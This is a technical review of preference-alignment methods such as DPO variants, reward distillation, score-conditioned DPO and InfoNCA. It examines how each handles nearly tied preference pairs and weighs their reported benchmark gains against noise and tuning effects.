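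γ-PO's gains over plain DPO are small. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 1.0 to 2.8 points on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.5 points on the raw win rates. It added 1.1 to 5.7 points when applied to SimPO. Sun and colleagues also reversed labels at random for one model. γ-PO's lead over SimPO, averaged over three scores, was 2.1 points on the original labels, 1.4 with 10% reversed and 1.6 with 20% reversed. The lead didn't grow with the noise, so the gain probably comes from something other than handling bad labels.

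### Asking which preference is stronger

People find it hard to put a number on how much better one response is than another, and two annotators who agree on the winner may give very different ratings. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose showing an annotator two labelled pairs, possibly from different prompts, and asking the easier question of which pair has the bigger difference in quality.

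The answer says that one reward gap exceeds another. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the implicit margin of the weaker pair, $\beta h_{\text{weak}}$, as the offset for the stronger one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h_{\text{strong}} - \mathrm{clip}(\beta h_{\text{weak}})\big).$$

Training treats the offset as a constant because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing its ranking of the weaker pair. To keep the loss from exploding, the method clips the offset between zero and a set maximum and computes it with a slowly updated copy of the model. The method requires no scale conversion, but the comparisons fix only the order of the margins, so the stronger pair's margin can still grow without limit.

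Only the stronger pair in each comparison gets an update, so how often a near tie affects training depends on how a developer picks the comparisons. With random sampling, a pair stronger than 10% of the dataset is the stronger one in about 10% of its comparisons, and a pair stronger than 90% is the stronger one in about 90%. Clear wins therefore get many more updates than near ties. Chittepu and colleagues tested an alternative, iterative sampling, which makes every pair the stronger one equally often.

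In their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback's scores. With iterative sampling, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline at ranking test pairs, although it did worse on strong pairs and gained only on weak ones. Random sampling gave lower accuracy, but its implicit margins correlated better with the score gaps. They report that random sampling also led to better generated responses, and conclude that improving accuracy on weak pairs can make the writing worse. This is evidence for giving near ties fewer updates, at least when the labels come from AI scores.

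DPO-PoP also beat a version of ODPO that used the actual score differences as offsets, even though those differences contain more information than comparisons between them. The differences are in the judge's units, so an unsuitable scale may have hurt ODPO's performance.

### What reward distillation guarantees

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves that minimising the distillation loss gives the same model as solving the RLHF objective with the same rewards. The exact RLHF solution gives any two responses a log-ratio margin of $g/\beta$, so its distillation loss is zero. Conversely, a model with zero loss on every possible pair has the same probability ratios as the exact solution, and since probabilities sum to one, it must be the same model. Unlike Cal-DPO, distillation doesn't need centered rewards, because $Z(x)$ cancels.

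The guarantee holds for any β and doesn't assume Bradley–Terry preferences. It requires finite rewards, a reference model that gives every response some probability, and training data that cover every pair of responses. Real data usually have only two responses per prompt, so training can still lower the probability of both, as in DPO.

The result also concerns the rewards the developer supplies, which may be wrong. A reward model fitted to one label per pair has the same loss as DPO and could also memorize the labels. The paper argues that a separate reward model is easier to regularize, and that any finite reward at least keeps the rejected response's probability above zero. But a finite gap can still be far too large for a pair that is nearly tied. Distillation helps with weak pairs to the extent that the reward model has learned from similar pairs instead of memorizing each label.

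### An ensemble of reward models

To protect against a bad reward model, the paper trains several and aims for the best worst-case improvement over the reference model. The practical version, e-DPO, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \min_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(r_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

For each batch, the model trains on the reward model $r_i$ that best matches its current implicit margins. Every margin starts at zero, so the first updates follow the reward model with the smallest reward differences in the batch. The KL term runs in the opposite direction to the one in RLHF. It averages over the reference model's responses, so it grows when the trained model stops producing responses that the reference model often produces.

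The paper justifies this loss with a theorem. According to the theorem, among the optimal policies for the individual reward models, the one closest to the reference model has the best worst-case improvement. This can fail for a short list of reward models. If two of them disagree completely about which response is better, the safest choice is the reference model, but it is not optimal for either reward model. The theorem holds if the list also includes every weighted average of its members, because the average of two opposite rewards is zero for both responses. The same problem arises when reward models disagree on a near tie, and e-DPO then relies on the KL term to limit the damage.

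### Experiments with biased preference data

The paper's main experiment used the length-biased data mentioned earlier. The researchers trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel every pair. The oracle favored summaries at least 10% longer than the alternative in 61% of cases. The researchers drew training sets of 30,000 pairs from this data, in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. They scored each trained model's summaries with the oracle.

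e-DPO used five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, e-DPO was generally the best of the distillation methods, all of which beat DPO and IPO. The reward model that the policy matched most closely often had the opposite bias to the training data, which suggests that the ensemble helped by correcting that bias. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding the KL term to DPO without distillation gave no comparable benefit.

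These results support distillation when the sample of pairs is biased. They provide less evidence about weak preferences, because the oracle set every label and the researchers didn't report results by reward gap. The oracle also started from the same small language model as the reward models that supplied the training targets, so methods that used those targets may have had an advantage in the scoring.

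The gains almost vanished on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers added no bias. Distillation from one reward model won 48.2% of comparisons with DPO and lost 48.2%. The ensemble version won 49.7% and lost 46.9%.

### How DRDO uses the reward gap

Direct reward distillation and policy optimization (DRDO), which Nath and colleagues proposed in 2024 and revised in 2025, combines a reward gap with a separate term for the label. It has no reference model. Training begins with an oracle, in this case a language model with an extra output layer, or reward head, that produces a score. With $r_c$ and $r_r$ as its scores for the chosen and rejected responses, the oracle's loss is

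$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{oracle}} = -(1-a)\log\sigma(r_c-r_r) - a\log\pi_{\text{oracle}}(y_c\mid x).$$

The second term, with weight $a$, keeps the oracle able to write text, which Nath and colleagues expect to make its scores more reliable on unfamiliar responses. The oracle then stays fixed while a second model, the student, trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRDO}} = (g-\hat g)^2 - \alpha\,(1-\hat p)^{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}.$$

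Here $g$ is the oracle's reward gap and $\hat g$ is the gap between the scores from the student's own reward head. The first term resembles reward distillation but doesn't contain the student's log-ratios, so matching the oracle's gap on a near tie doesn't give the responses the right probabilities. The term can affect the student's responses only through the layers that the reward head shares with the rest of the model. In a small test on 40 prompts, full DRDO beat a version with only the first term 90% to 10%, and a version with only the other term 85% to 15%.

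The second term is the focal term. Its factor $(1-\hat p)^{\gamma}$ reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right, as focal losses do. Nath and colleagues say that it strengthens updates when preference signals are weak, which they identify with $\hat p\approx 0.5$. But $\hat p$ measures the student's confidence. If the chosen response has a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, $\hat p$ is 0.12 and the factor is 0.78 at γ = 2, whether the annotators split 60–40 or 95–5. In their appendix, they warn against confusing the true preference probability with the model's confidence.

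The factor is also largest when the student strongly favors the rejected response. At γ = 2, it falls to 0.25 when the student is undecided ($\hat p$ = 0.5). The full gradient has a second part, from the change in the factor itself. Nath and colleagues drop this part from their analysis because the factor is at most 1 and α is small, but the part they keep also contains the factor and α. With whole-response probabilities, as in their analysis, the omitted part is about ten times as large as the part they keep in this example. It pushes the two responses apart, most strongly when $\hat p$ is near one third. DRDO may therefore focus on pairs that are hard for the student to separate, but people may not find those pairs hard to judge.

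### Does DPO underfit near ties?

Nath and colleagues motivate DRDO by claiming that DPO underfits near ties. They prove that when the preference probability for a pair of responses is one half, DPO gives both the same implicit reward. They conclude that the model has failed to distinguish the responses and missed the preference information.

The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the two responses in a pair with a 50–50 vote have equal true rewards, as the paper derives in an earlier step. A model that treats the responses as equally good has therefore learned everything the vote contains. Its average update is zero because it has reached the minimum, not because DPO has lost the signal. With a single label, the first update is not zero, since the slope at that point is $-\beta/2$ for every pair.

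By the same lemma, DPO can also treat a near tie as a certain win and increase the reward margin without limit. This is overfitting, which results from memorizing a single label, whereas equal rewards result from averaging over many labels and are not a failure.

Nath and colleagues argue that e-DPO can also widen the margin between two nearly tied responses without limit. This contradicts their assumption that rewards are finite, because the distillation loss is lowest when the implicit margin equals the reward gap, and that gap is zero for a tie.

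They also argue that Bradley–Terry can't represent near ties. In their example, 90% of judges prefer B to A and 67% prefer C to A, but B and C are tied. No set of rewards fits all three figures, since the first two imply that B should beat C 82% of the time. The conflict comes from the combination of figures, since equal rewards for B and C would fit perfectly if 90% also preferred C to A.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Equal scores from an AI judge can hide a real preference, and a 60–40 pair contains some information. Training that ends too early would leave such a pair below its correct margin. More labels, or longer training with a finite target, would fix this. But DRDO's focal term has no target, and it keeps favoring the labelled winner even when the oracle scores the two responses equally.

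### DRDO's win rates

To test DRDO on weak preferences, Nath and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4o compare its summaries of about 1,000 news articles with those of other models. They repeated the training on two subsets of about 10,000 pairs each. One subset had high annotator confidence and a large edit distance between the paired summaries, and the other had low confidence and a small edit distance.

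| Training pairs | DRDO's win rate against DPO | DRDO's win rate against e-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| High confidence, large edit distance | 79.1% | 80.9% |
| Low confidence, small edit distance | 79.8% | 79.0% |

If DRDO had an advantage specific to weak pairs, its lead should be largest in the last row. Its lead over DPO is 0.7 points larger there than in the high-confidence row, but its lead over e-DPO is 1.9 points smaller. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so both differences could be noise. DRDO does equally well on both subsets. Because the subsets differ in both confidence and edit distance, even a clear difference between them could have come from either.

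The size of the lead is also uncertain. GPT-4o preferred the human-written summary to DRDO's in 52.8% of cases, to e-DPO's in 54.4% and to DPO's in 58.5%. Under Bradley–Terry, those figures would imply that DRDO beats DPO only 56% of the time, not 81%. The judge may have reacted to a consistent difference in style between the models that mattered less beside a human summary. (The paper's text says that GPT-4o slightly preferred generated summaries, but its table and its ranking of the methods both imply the opposite.)

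Other tests gave mixed support. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DRDO beat DPO 61.6% of the time. On UltraFeedback its win rate against DPO reached 88%, but the judge was the oracle reward model that had supplied DRDO's training targets. Unlike DPO, DRDO also uses no reference model and trains directly on the chosen response's likelihood, so even a reliable lead wouldn't show that the reward gap was responsible.

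### Turning the comparison off for near ties

A later method from the same group, diverse preference learning (DPL; Nath et al., 2025), treats near ties in the opposite way. Its loss has three terms, which make the chosen response more likely, widen the margin between the two responses, and make the rejected response less likely. The scores determine the weight of each term. On UltraFeedback, a response that scores at least 7 out of 10 counts as accepted, one below 4 as rejected, and anything in between as partially accepted.

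| Scores | Raise the chosen response | Widen the margin | Lower the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 and 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | ¾ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 and 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 6 | 1 | ¾ | 0 |

For tied pairs, DPL ignores which response won and uses the absolute scores. It trains the model to imitate both responses if they are excellent and to avoid both if they are poor. DPO can't do either, because its loss depends only on the difference between the responses. This is a better argument that DPO misses information in near ties than the one about equal rewards.

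The thresholds are crude, though, because DPL compares two scores only if they fall on different sides of a threshold, however far apart they are. It compares 7 with 6 but not 10 with 7, since 10 and 7 both count as accepted.

To see whether tied pairs were worth keeping, Nath and colleagues trained again without them. They used a small reward model to compare the results with four other methods on UltraFeedback. With the ties included, the better version of DPL had win rates 0.6 to 2.1 points higher, and a version that scores responses by their average log-probability per token gained 1.3 to 4.7 points. The ties seem to contain useful information even with the comparison turned off, although removing them also left the model with fewer examples to imitate. Nath and colleagues didn't train a version that kept the comparison on for tied pairs, which would have tested DRDO's premise directly.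 They also didn't include DPO among the four methods.

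## Conditioning the model on reward scores

A developer can also keep the loss unchanged and put each response's score into the prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* by relabelling the preference data, so existing DPO code can train on it as is.

### Two copies of every pair

The method needs a score for each response, which most AI-labelled datasets already contain. It makes two copies of every preference pair and adds an instruction to the prompt in each. In the first copy, the instruction is to write a response with the chosen response's score, and the labels stay the same. In the second, the instruction specifies the rejected response's score, and the labels are swapped so that the rejected response becomes the preferred one. After training, the developer always requests the top score, which is 10 on UltraFeedback's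 scale.

The swap follows from a new reward. If the prompt asks for a score $g$, a response with score $s$ gets

$$R = -(g-s)^2.$$

The response that matches the request has a reward of zero, and the other response has a negative one.

In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' main example, two responses have scores of 9 and 8. If DPO memorises the single label, it gives the first response all the probability and the second none, although the second is nearly as good. They call this unlearning. A model trained on both copies of the pair should instead produce the first response when prompted for a score of 9 and the second when prompted for an 8.

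In a second example, three responses have scores of 9, 1 and 0. The preference labels rank each of the first two above the third but do not compare them with each other. Since both won their only comparison, DPO can split the probability between them in any proportion. The scores provide the missing information about how much better the first response is than the second.

### An exact tie and a narrow win

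Let $h_9$ be the log-ratio margin of the 9 over the 8 when the prompt asks for 9, and let $h_8$ be the same margin when the prompt asks for 8. The two copies contribute

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta h_9) - \log\sigma(-\beta h_8).$$

With β = 0.1, the loss takes these values:

| $h_9$ | $h_8$ | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.254 |
| 20 | −20 | 0.254 |
| 46 | −46 | 0.020 |

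A model that ignores the requested score has the same margin in both columns, so its loss is lowest when that margin is zero. It can lower the loss further only by using the score.

If both responses score 8, the two copies of the pair have the same prompt and opposite labels. They therefore share one margin, and their combined loss is lowest when that margin is zero. If the model has already separated the two responses, training pulls them back together, whereas DPO with an arbitrary label would push them apart without limit. However, a pair tied at 9 and a pair tied at 2 have the same loss, so neither teaches the model what a response scoring 9 looks like.

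This protection disappears if the scores differ at all. Responses scored 8.1 and 8 get separate prompts with one label each, and both margins are unbounded, as in plain DPO. Reward models usually give continuous scores, so exact ties are rare in the data they rank. Relabelling therefore doesn't prevent overfitting to narrow wins, because the model can memorise which response goes with which score.

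The consequences depend on how the model behaves when the prompt specifies a score of 10, which neither copy of this pair does. Under the reward formula, the response scored 9 then leads the one scored 8 by 3 units (−1 against −4), compared with 1 unit when the prompt specifies 9. Responses scored 3 and 2 would be 15 units apart. A model that had learned the formula perfectly would therefore separate near ties more sharply in use than in training, especially between poor responses. A real model might treat "10" like "9". Neither outcome reflects how judges would vote. If 60% of them prefer the response scored 9, the correct implicit margin is still 0.41.

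### What the convergence theorem assumes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that their method falls short of the optimal policy by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of relabelled pairs. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the new reward. The true reward function must belong to a known class of limited complexity, with values in a range of width $B$. That class, the set of prompts and the set of scores must be convex and compact. The data must also be informative enough about the responses of both the optimal policy and a supervised model when the prompt asks for the top score.

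The theorem also concerns a different loss. It adds a term that keeps the supervised model's responses likely under the top-score prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{sft}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,g^*)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is the supervised model, $g^*$ is the top score and η sets the term's strength. Plain DPO does not include this term, and the experiments use plain DPO or its label-smoothed version on the relabelled data.

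The bound on rewards is a larger problem for weak pairs. The practical method always labels the response that matches the requested score as the winner, but under the theorem's preference model, the response scored 9 should beat the one scored 8 only 73% of the time when the prompt asks for a 9. Labels that always favor the same response imply an infinite reward gap, which the bound excludes, so the theorem does not cover the situation that causes overfitting.

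The guarantee is also very loose, because it contains a factor of $(1+e^B)^2$. With scores from 1 to 10, squared differences reach 81, so the factor is about $10^{70}$. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 would reduce it to 14, but the response scored 9 should then beat the one scored 8 only 50.3% of the time.

### Results on Qwen2-7B

The main experiments used UltraFeedback with its GPT-4 scores. AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Qwen2-7B-Instruct were as follows:

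| Training | Score requested | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 20.93% | 18.22% |
| DPO | none | 21.46% | 19.35% |
| DPO | 10 | 24.44% | 20.75% |
| Augmented, half the data | 10 | 29.56% | 28.30% |
| Augmented | 10 | 31.17% | 27.58% |
| Augmented | 8 | 28.66% | 25.57% |
| Augmented | 6 | 25.56% | 18.88% |

Relabelling raised the length-controlled win rate by 9.7 points over DPO. Prompting the ordinary DPO model for a response with a score of 10 raised it by 3.0 points, so the wording of the prompt explains at most about a third of the improvement. The half-data run, which used half the prompts but as many training pairs as DPO, still gained 8.1 points. On Gemma-2-9B, the half-data run gained only 2.4 points, compared with 8.6 with the full data, so the amount of data mattered much more there.

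Requesting a higher score improves the quality of the responses. But the augmented model has a higher length-controlled win rate when asked for a 6 than the DPO model has when asked for a 10, so some of the improvement seems to apply whatever score is requested.

Bounding the margins can't explain the gain on Qwen2. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained both the baseline and augmented versions of Qwen2 and Gemma using cDPO with label smoothing of ε = 0.3. At this setting, the loss for any single label is lowest at an implicit margin of 0.85, so the baseline already had a finite target. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained without smoothing, gained less from relabelling.

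### Other models and academic tests

The next table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and average scores on six academic benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. The last row gives results for a Gemma-2-9B model already trained on UltraFeedback with SPPO.

| | AlpacaEval 2: start | DPO | Augmented | Academic: start | DPO | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
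| Mistral-7B | 19.65 | 18.76 | 25.99 | 49.21 | 50.34 | 50.05 |
| Qwen2-7B | 20.93 | 21.46 | 31.17 | 53.65 | 53.74 | 54.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.79 | 28.67 | 31.20 | 51.78 | 53.50 | 54.37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.20 | 50.70 | 59.27 | 58.02 | 59.22 | 59.75 |
| SPPO | 55.60 | 52.75 | 60.97 | 57.77 | 58.77 | 59.55 |

More DPO on the same data made the SPPO model worse on AlpacaEval 2, while training on the relabelled data made it better. The relabelled data raised its raw win rate even more, from 49.61% to 66.41%, but also made its answers 40% longer. Longer answers don't explain the results for every model, because Qwen2's answers stayed the same length and Llama's became slightly shorter.

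Relabelling made little difference to the academic scores. Mistral's average fell slightly compared with DPO, and the other four models' averages rose by less than a point. Llama's increase came entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Llama's average on the other five benchmarks fell by 0.3 points.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also compared their method with their own version of RPO, the target-margin loss from the Nemotron report. RPO scored 20.29% on Qwen2 and 43.14% on Gemma, lower than the starting model in both cases. These poor results may reflect an unsuitable score conversion, so they aren't strong evidence against fitting the reward gap.

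### Does preserving good rejected responses explain the gain?

To look for unlearning, the researchers measured the log-probability of rejected test responses with scores of at least 5. On Qwen2, DPO lowered it substantially. The augmented model's log-probability stayed much closer to the starting model's, though still slightly below it. The researchers don't specify which score the prompt requested. The result would be most informative if the prompt requested 10, because developers would use the model that way. If it requested each response's own score, the result would be weaker evidence, since the model had trained to make such responses likely under that prompt.

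In an ablation, removing the copies conditioned on the scores of good rejected responses lowered Qwen2's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.17% to 29.36%. The model trained without them still beat DPO by 7.9 points. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so the 1.8-point drop could be due to chance.

In a further experiment, the researchers sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 19,800 prompts. They paired the best with the worst, as ranked by either PairRM, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, or ArmoRM, a much stronger one with 8 billion. One version kept only the copies whose prompts specified the chosen response's score, so no labels were reversed. Before this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 22.92%.

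| | Ranked by PairRM | Ranked by ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.76% | 42.32% |
| Chosen response's score only | 44.72% | 48.73% |
| Both scores | 48.20% | |

The one-sided version gained 6.4 points with ArmoRM, even though it doesn't protect rejected responses and exact ties no longer cancel. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that a strong judge rarely rejects a good response, so the reversed copies matter only when the judge is weak. The one-sided version's gains were less clear in raw win rate, which rose by 2.6 points with ArmoRM but fell by 1.1 with PairRM. Pairing the best of five responses with the worst also leaves few near ties, yet the method still helped.

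### Relabelling with DPO's implicit reward

When a dataset has only binary labels, Zhang, Liu and colleagues train a model with DPO, compute its implicit reward for every response, and use those rewards as the scores. They then start again from the original model and train on the relabelled pairs. On Qwen2, these scores worked about as well as GPT-4's. Training with them reached 32.61% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 31.17% for training with GPT-4's scores. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, the results were 28.3 with the implicit rewards and 30.1 with GPT-4's scores.

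The paper takes this as evidence that a single round of DPO doesn't use all the information in the data. The result also casts doubt on the importance of absolute quality, since implicit rewards aren't comparable between prompts. One possible explanation is that the DPO model learned from many similar pairs instead of memorising each label, which would make its scores less noisy than the labels.

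### SteerLM and directional preference alignment

Putting scores in the prompt predates reward-augmented DPO. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from NVIDIA, proposed it as an alternative to RLHF that lets users choose the kind of response they want. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes the procedure, a prediction model first rates responses on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. The language model is then trained to imitate each response with its ratings in the prompt. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly puts scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in the prompt.

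SteerLM never compares two responses, so it has no margin to overfit. If two responses to a prompt both score 8, the imitation loss is lowest when the model, asked for an 8, gives each half the probability. Its weakness is that nothing checks whether a generated response has the requested score. *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges this and describes a second version, which samples several responses and trains the model towards those that fit the request. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that its own implementation of SteerLM, which differed from NVIDIA's, drifted far from the starting model. Researchers still use the approach as a baseline, for example in *Steerable by Design* (2026).

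Users can also request combinations of scores that don't exist. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of requesting a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A few words can't summarise the play well, so the response may be unpredictable.

Directional preference alignment uses weights instead of requested scores. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. A response that scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity gets a total of 20, while a shorter one that scores 60 and 40 gets 24 and is preferred. With all the weight on helpfulness, the longer response would be preferred. Some response always has the highest total, so a user can't make an impossible request.

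Wang and colleagues sample 16 responses for each prompt and set of weights, keep the one with the highest total, and fine-tune the model on it with the weights in the prompt. A response that narrowly loses has no direct effect on training. Choosing between near ties at random would do little harm, because the model would imitate a good response either way.

Wang and colleagues found that the method achieved a better trade-off between helpfulness and brevity than DPO or SteerLM when scored by their reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, it beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. They suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's judge, had different preferences.

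### InfoNCA puts the scores back into the loss

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use scores without conditioning on them. Their method, InfoNCA, takes several responses to a prompt and turns their scores $s_i$ into soft labels that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}}.$$

The model's implicit rewards are trained to match these labels. At α = 1, scores of 9, 8, 8 and 5 give labels of 57%, 21%, 21% and 1%. The optimal implicit reward margin between any two responses is their score difference divided by α. With two responses, the loss is the same as MMPO's soft-label loss with γ = 1/α, and it becomes the DPO loss as α approaches zero.

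The table shows the best implicit margin for a pair. For the augmented method, the prompt asks for the score of the better response.

| | Scores 8 and 8 | Scores 9 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | infinite |
| Augmented DPO | 0 | infinite |
| Augmented DPO, smoothing of 0.3 | 0 | 0.85 |
| InfoNCA, α = 1 | 0 | 1 |

InfoNCA handles near ties more gradually, but it needs a suitable α to convert the scores. Augmented DPO needs no conversion, because a score appears only as text in the prompt. Changing the scale moved Qwen2's win rate only to 29.85% for 1–5 and 31.81% for 1–100.

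In Chen and colleagues' experiments with four responses per prompt, InfoNCA won 56.9% of comparisons with standard DPO. A version of DPO that paired the best response with each of the other three won 58.1%, so InfoNCA's advantage may come as much from the extra responses as from the scores.

Chen and colleagues also propose NCA, which fits each implicit reward separately and includes the $\log Z(x)$ term that Cal-DPO omits, estimating it from the sampled responses. NCA kept chosen responses likely and did much better than DPO on reasoning benchmarks. But for a pair with only a binary label, the implicit rewards that minimize NCA's loss are 0.69 for the chosen response and minus infinity for the rejected one, so the margin is still unbounded.

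Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared several of these methods on AlpacaEval 2, starting from the supervised version of Zephyr-7B:

| | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.21% | 3.94% |
| DPO | 11.60% | 8.58% |
| SteerLM | | 8.21% |
| Directional preference alignment | 11.13% | 10.58% |
| InfoNCA, preference pairs | 13.68% | 11.00% |
| InfoNCA, scores | 14.83% | 11.34% |
| Augmented DPO | 16.66% | 13.37% |

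Augmented DPO ranked first, but its length-controlled lead over InfoNCA with scores is only 1.8 points. InfoNCA on preference pairs and DPO differ by 2.1 points even though they have the same loss. Training settings or chance must explain that difference, and could also explain augmented DPO's lead.

### The judge, and scores that are rare in the data

Asking the model for a 10 means asking for a response the judge would rate 10. If GPT-4 scores longer or more confident answers higher, the model can learn to associate those features with the top score. GPT-4 supplied the training scores and a GPT-4 model also judged the AlpacaEval 2 responses, so the benchmark may favor the same features. The PairRM experiment partly eases this concern, because scores by a much weaker judge from another source also produced a clear gain.

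Top scores are also sparse in preference data, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out. They expect the model to learn what a 10 should look like from responses scored 8 and 9. The win rates at 6, 8 and 10 fit this expectation, but a stricter test would remove every 10 from the training data and check whether responses requested at 10 still beat those requested at 9. High scores may also be concentrated on easy prompts. The model may be unable to write a 10 for a hard prompt, as with SteerLM's impossible combinations.

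Work on other media suggests that such control is only partial. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) tested five ways of feeding a requested score into a music generator. The correlation between the requested score and the reward obtained was between 0.44 and 0.52, and raising the request by 2 units raised the average reward by only 0.76 to 0.94. *QualiTeacher* (2026), which applies score conditioning to image restoration, warns that optimising for the judge's score can produce higher-scoring images with visible flaws.

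*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) trains an image generator with a version of DPO that conditions the model on wins and ties instead of numerical scores. These are recorded separately for qualities such as appearance and fidelity to the prompt, so a near tie on one quality can be recorded as a tie even if the image clearly wins on another. These studies extend the idea of conditioning but don't retest reward-augmented DPO on language models, and no independent group seems to have published a replication as of October 2026.

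## When the remedies beat tuning and better data

Most of the remedies so far outperformed DPO in the papers that introduced them. For a developer with weak preference pairs, it is simpler to tune DPO's own settings thoroughly, mainly β and the learning rate, or to train on better pairs. A new loss is worth adopting only if it still helps after both steps.

### The same search for every loss

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses with the same search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning they depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. ORPO scores a response by its odds (its probability divided by one minus that probability). Cal-DPO, NCA, a version of APO and an odds-based method called ASFT are pointwise, meaning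 they raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately.

The table shows each loss at its best settings. For summarization, GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the dataset's own. The Arena-Hard results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback.

| | Type | Summaries, win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0 |
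| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9 |
| APO | pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5 |

On summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so only ASFT differs clearly from DPO. On Arena-Hard, Cal-DPO trails DPO by 3.8 points, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, which is within the uncertainty. IPO, whose finite target should protect against memorized labels, scores the same as DPO.

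All four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If every ranking of the eight methods were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 70. The pairwise losses also all came out ahead on Mistral 7B. The Llama result held when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings, so one lucky setting doesn't explain it.

They suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity by moving all of a prompt's scores up or down together, which doesn't improve the ranking. The missing $\log Z(x)$ could also have hurt Cal-DPO, but NCA includes that term and did no better.

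Tuning mattered more than the choice of loss. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β. Adding one and tuning it raised their win rates on summaries by 7.0 and 43.4 points, while the eight tuned losses differed by only 5.4 points from best to worst.

The comparison covers only binary labels and omits label smoothing, soft labels, reward distillation and score conditioning, so it doesn't show that a loss using the size of the reward gap adds nothing. It also measures response quality, but not whether near ties end up with the right margins.

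Li's comparison includes more of the remedies but has a weaker design, because it uses each method's published default settings. On GSM8K, DPO averaged 49.8%, compared with 52.4% for IPO, 52.2% for Cal-DPO, 50.7% for cDPO and 45.8% for β-DPO. None of these differences from DPO was statistically significant. Li argues that tuning each variant would be unlikely to change the conclusion, which is hard to accept given the 43-point gain from tuning ASFT. A software fault also left 12 of the 20 variants with identical final losses on all five random seeds, although Li reports some spread in accuracy for every variant.

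Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's worked solutions, a simpler method, did at least as well as any of these losses, reaching 54.4% on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The preference methods trained on pairs of the model's own answers, so part of fine-tuning's advantage comes from better data.

### How much DPO's own settings matter

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the loss fixed and varied the settings. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the preference data released with Olmo 3. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 combinations of β and learning rate differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the better model wins about 84.5% of comparisons. DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points, and the worst settings left the model weaker than before preference training.

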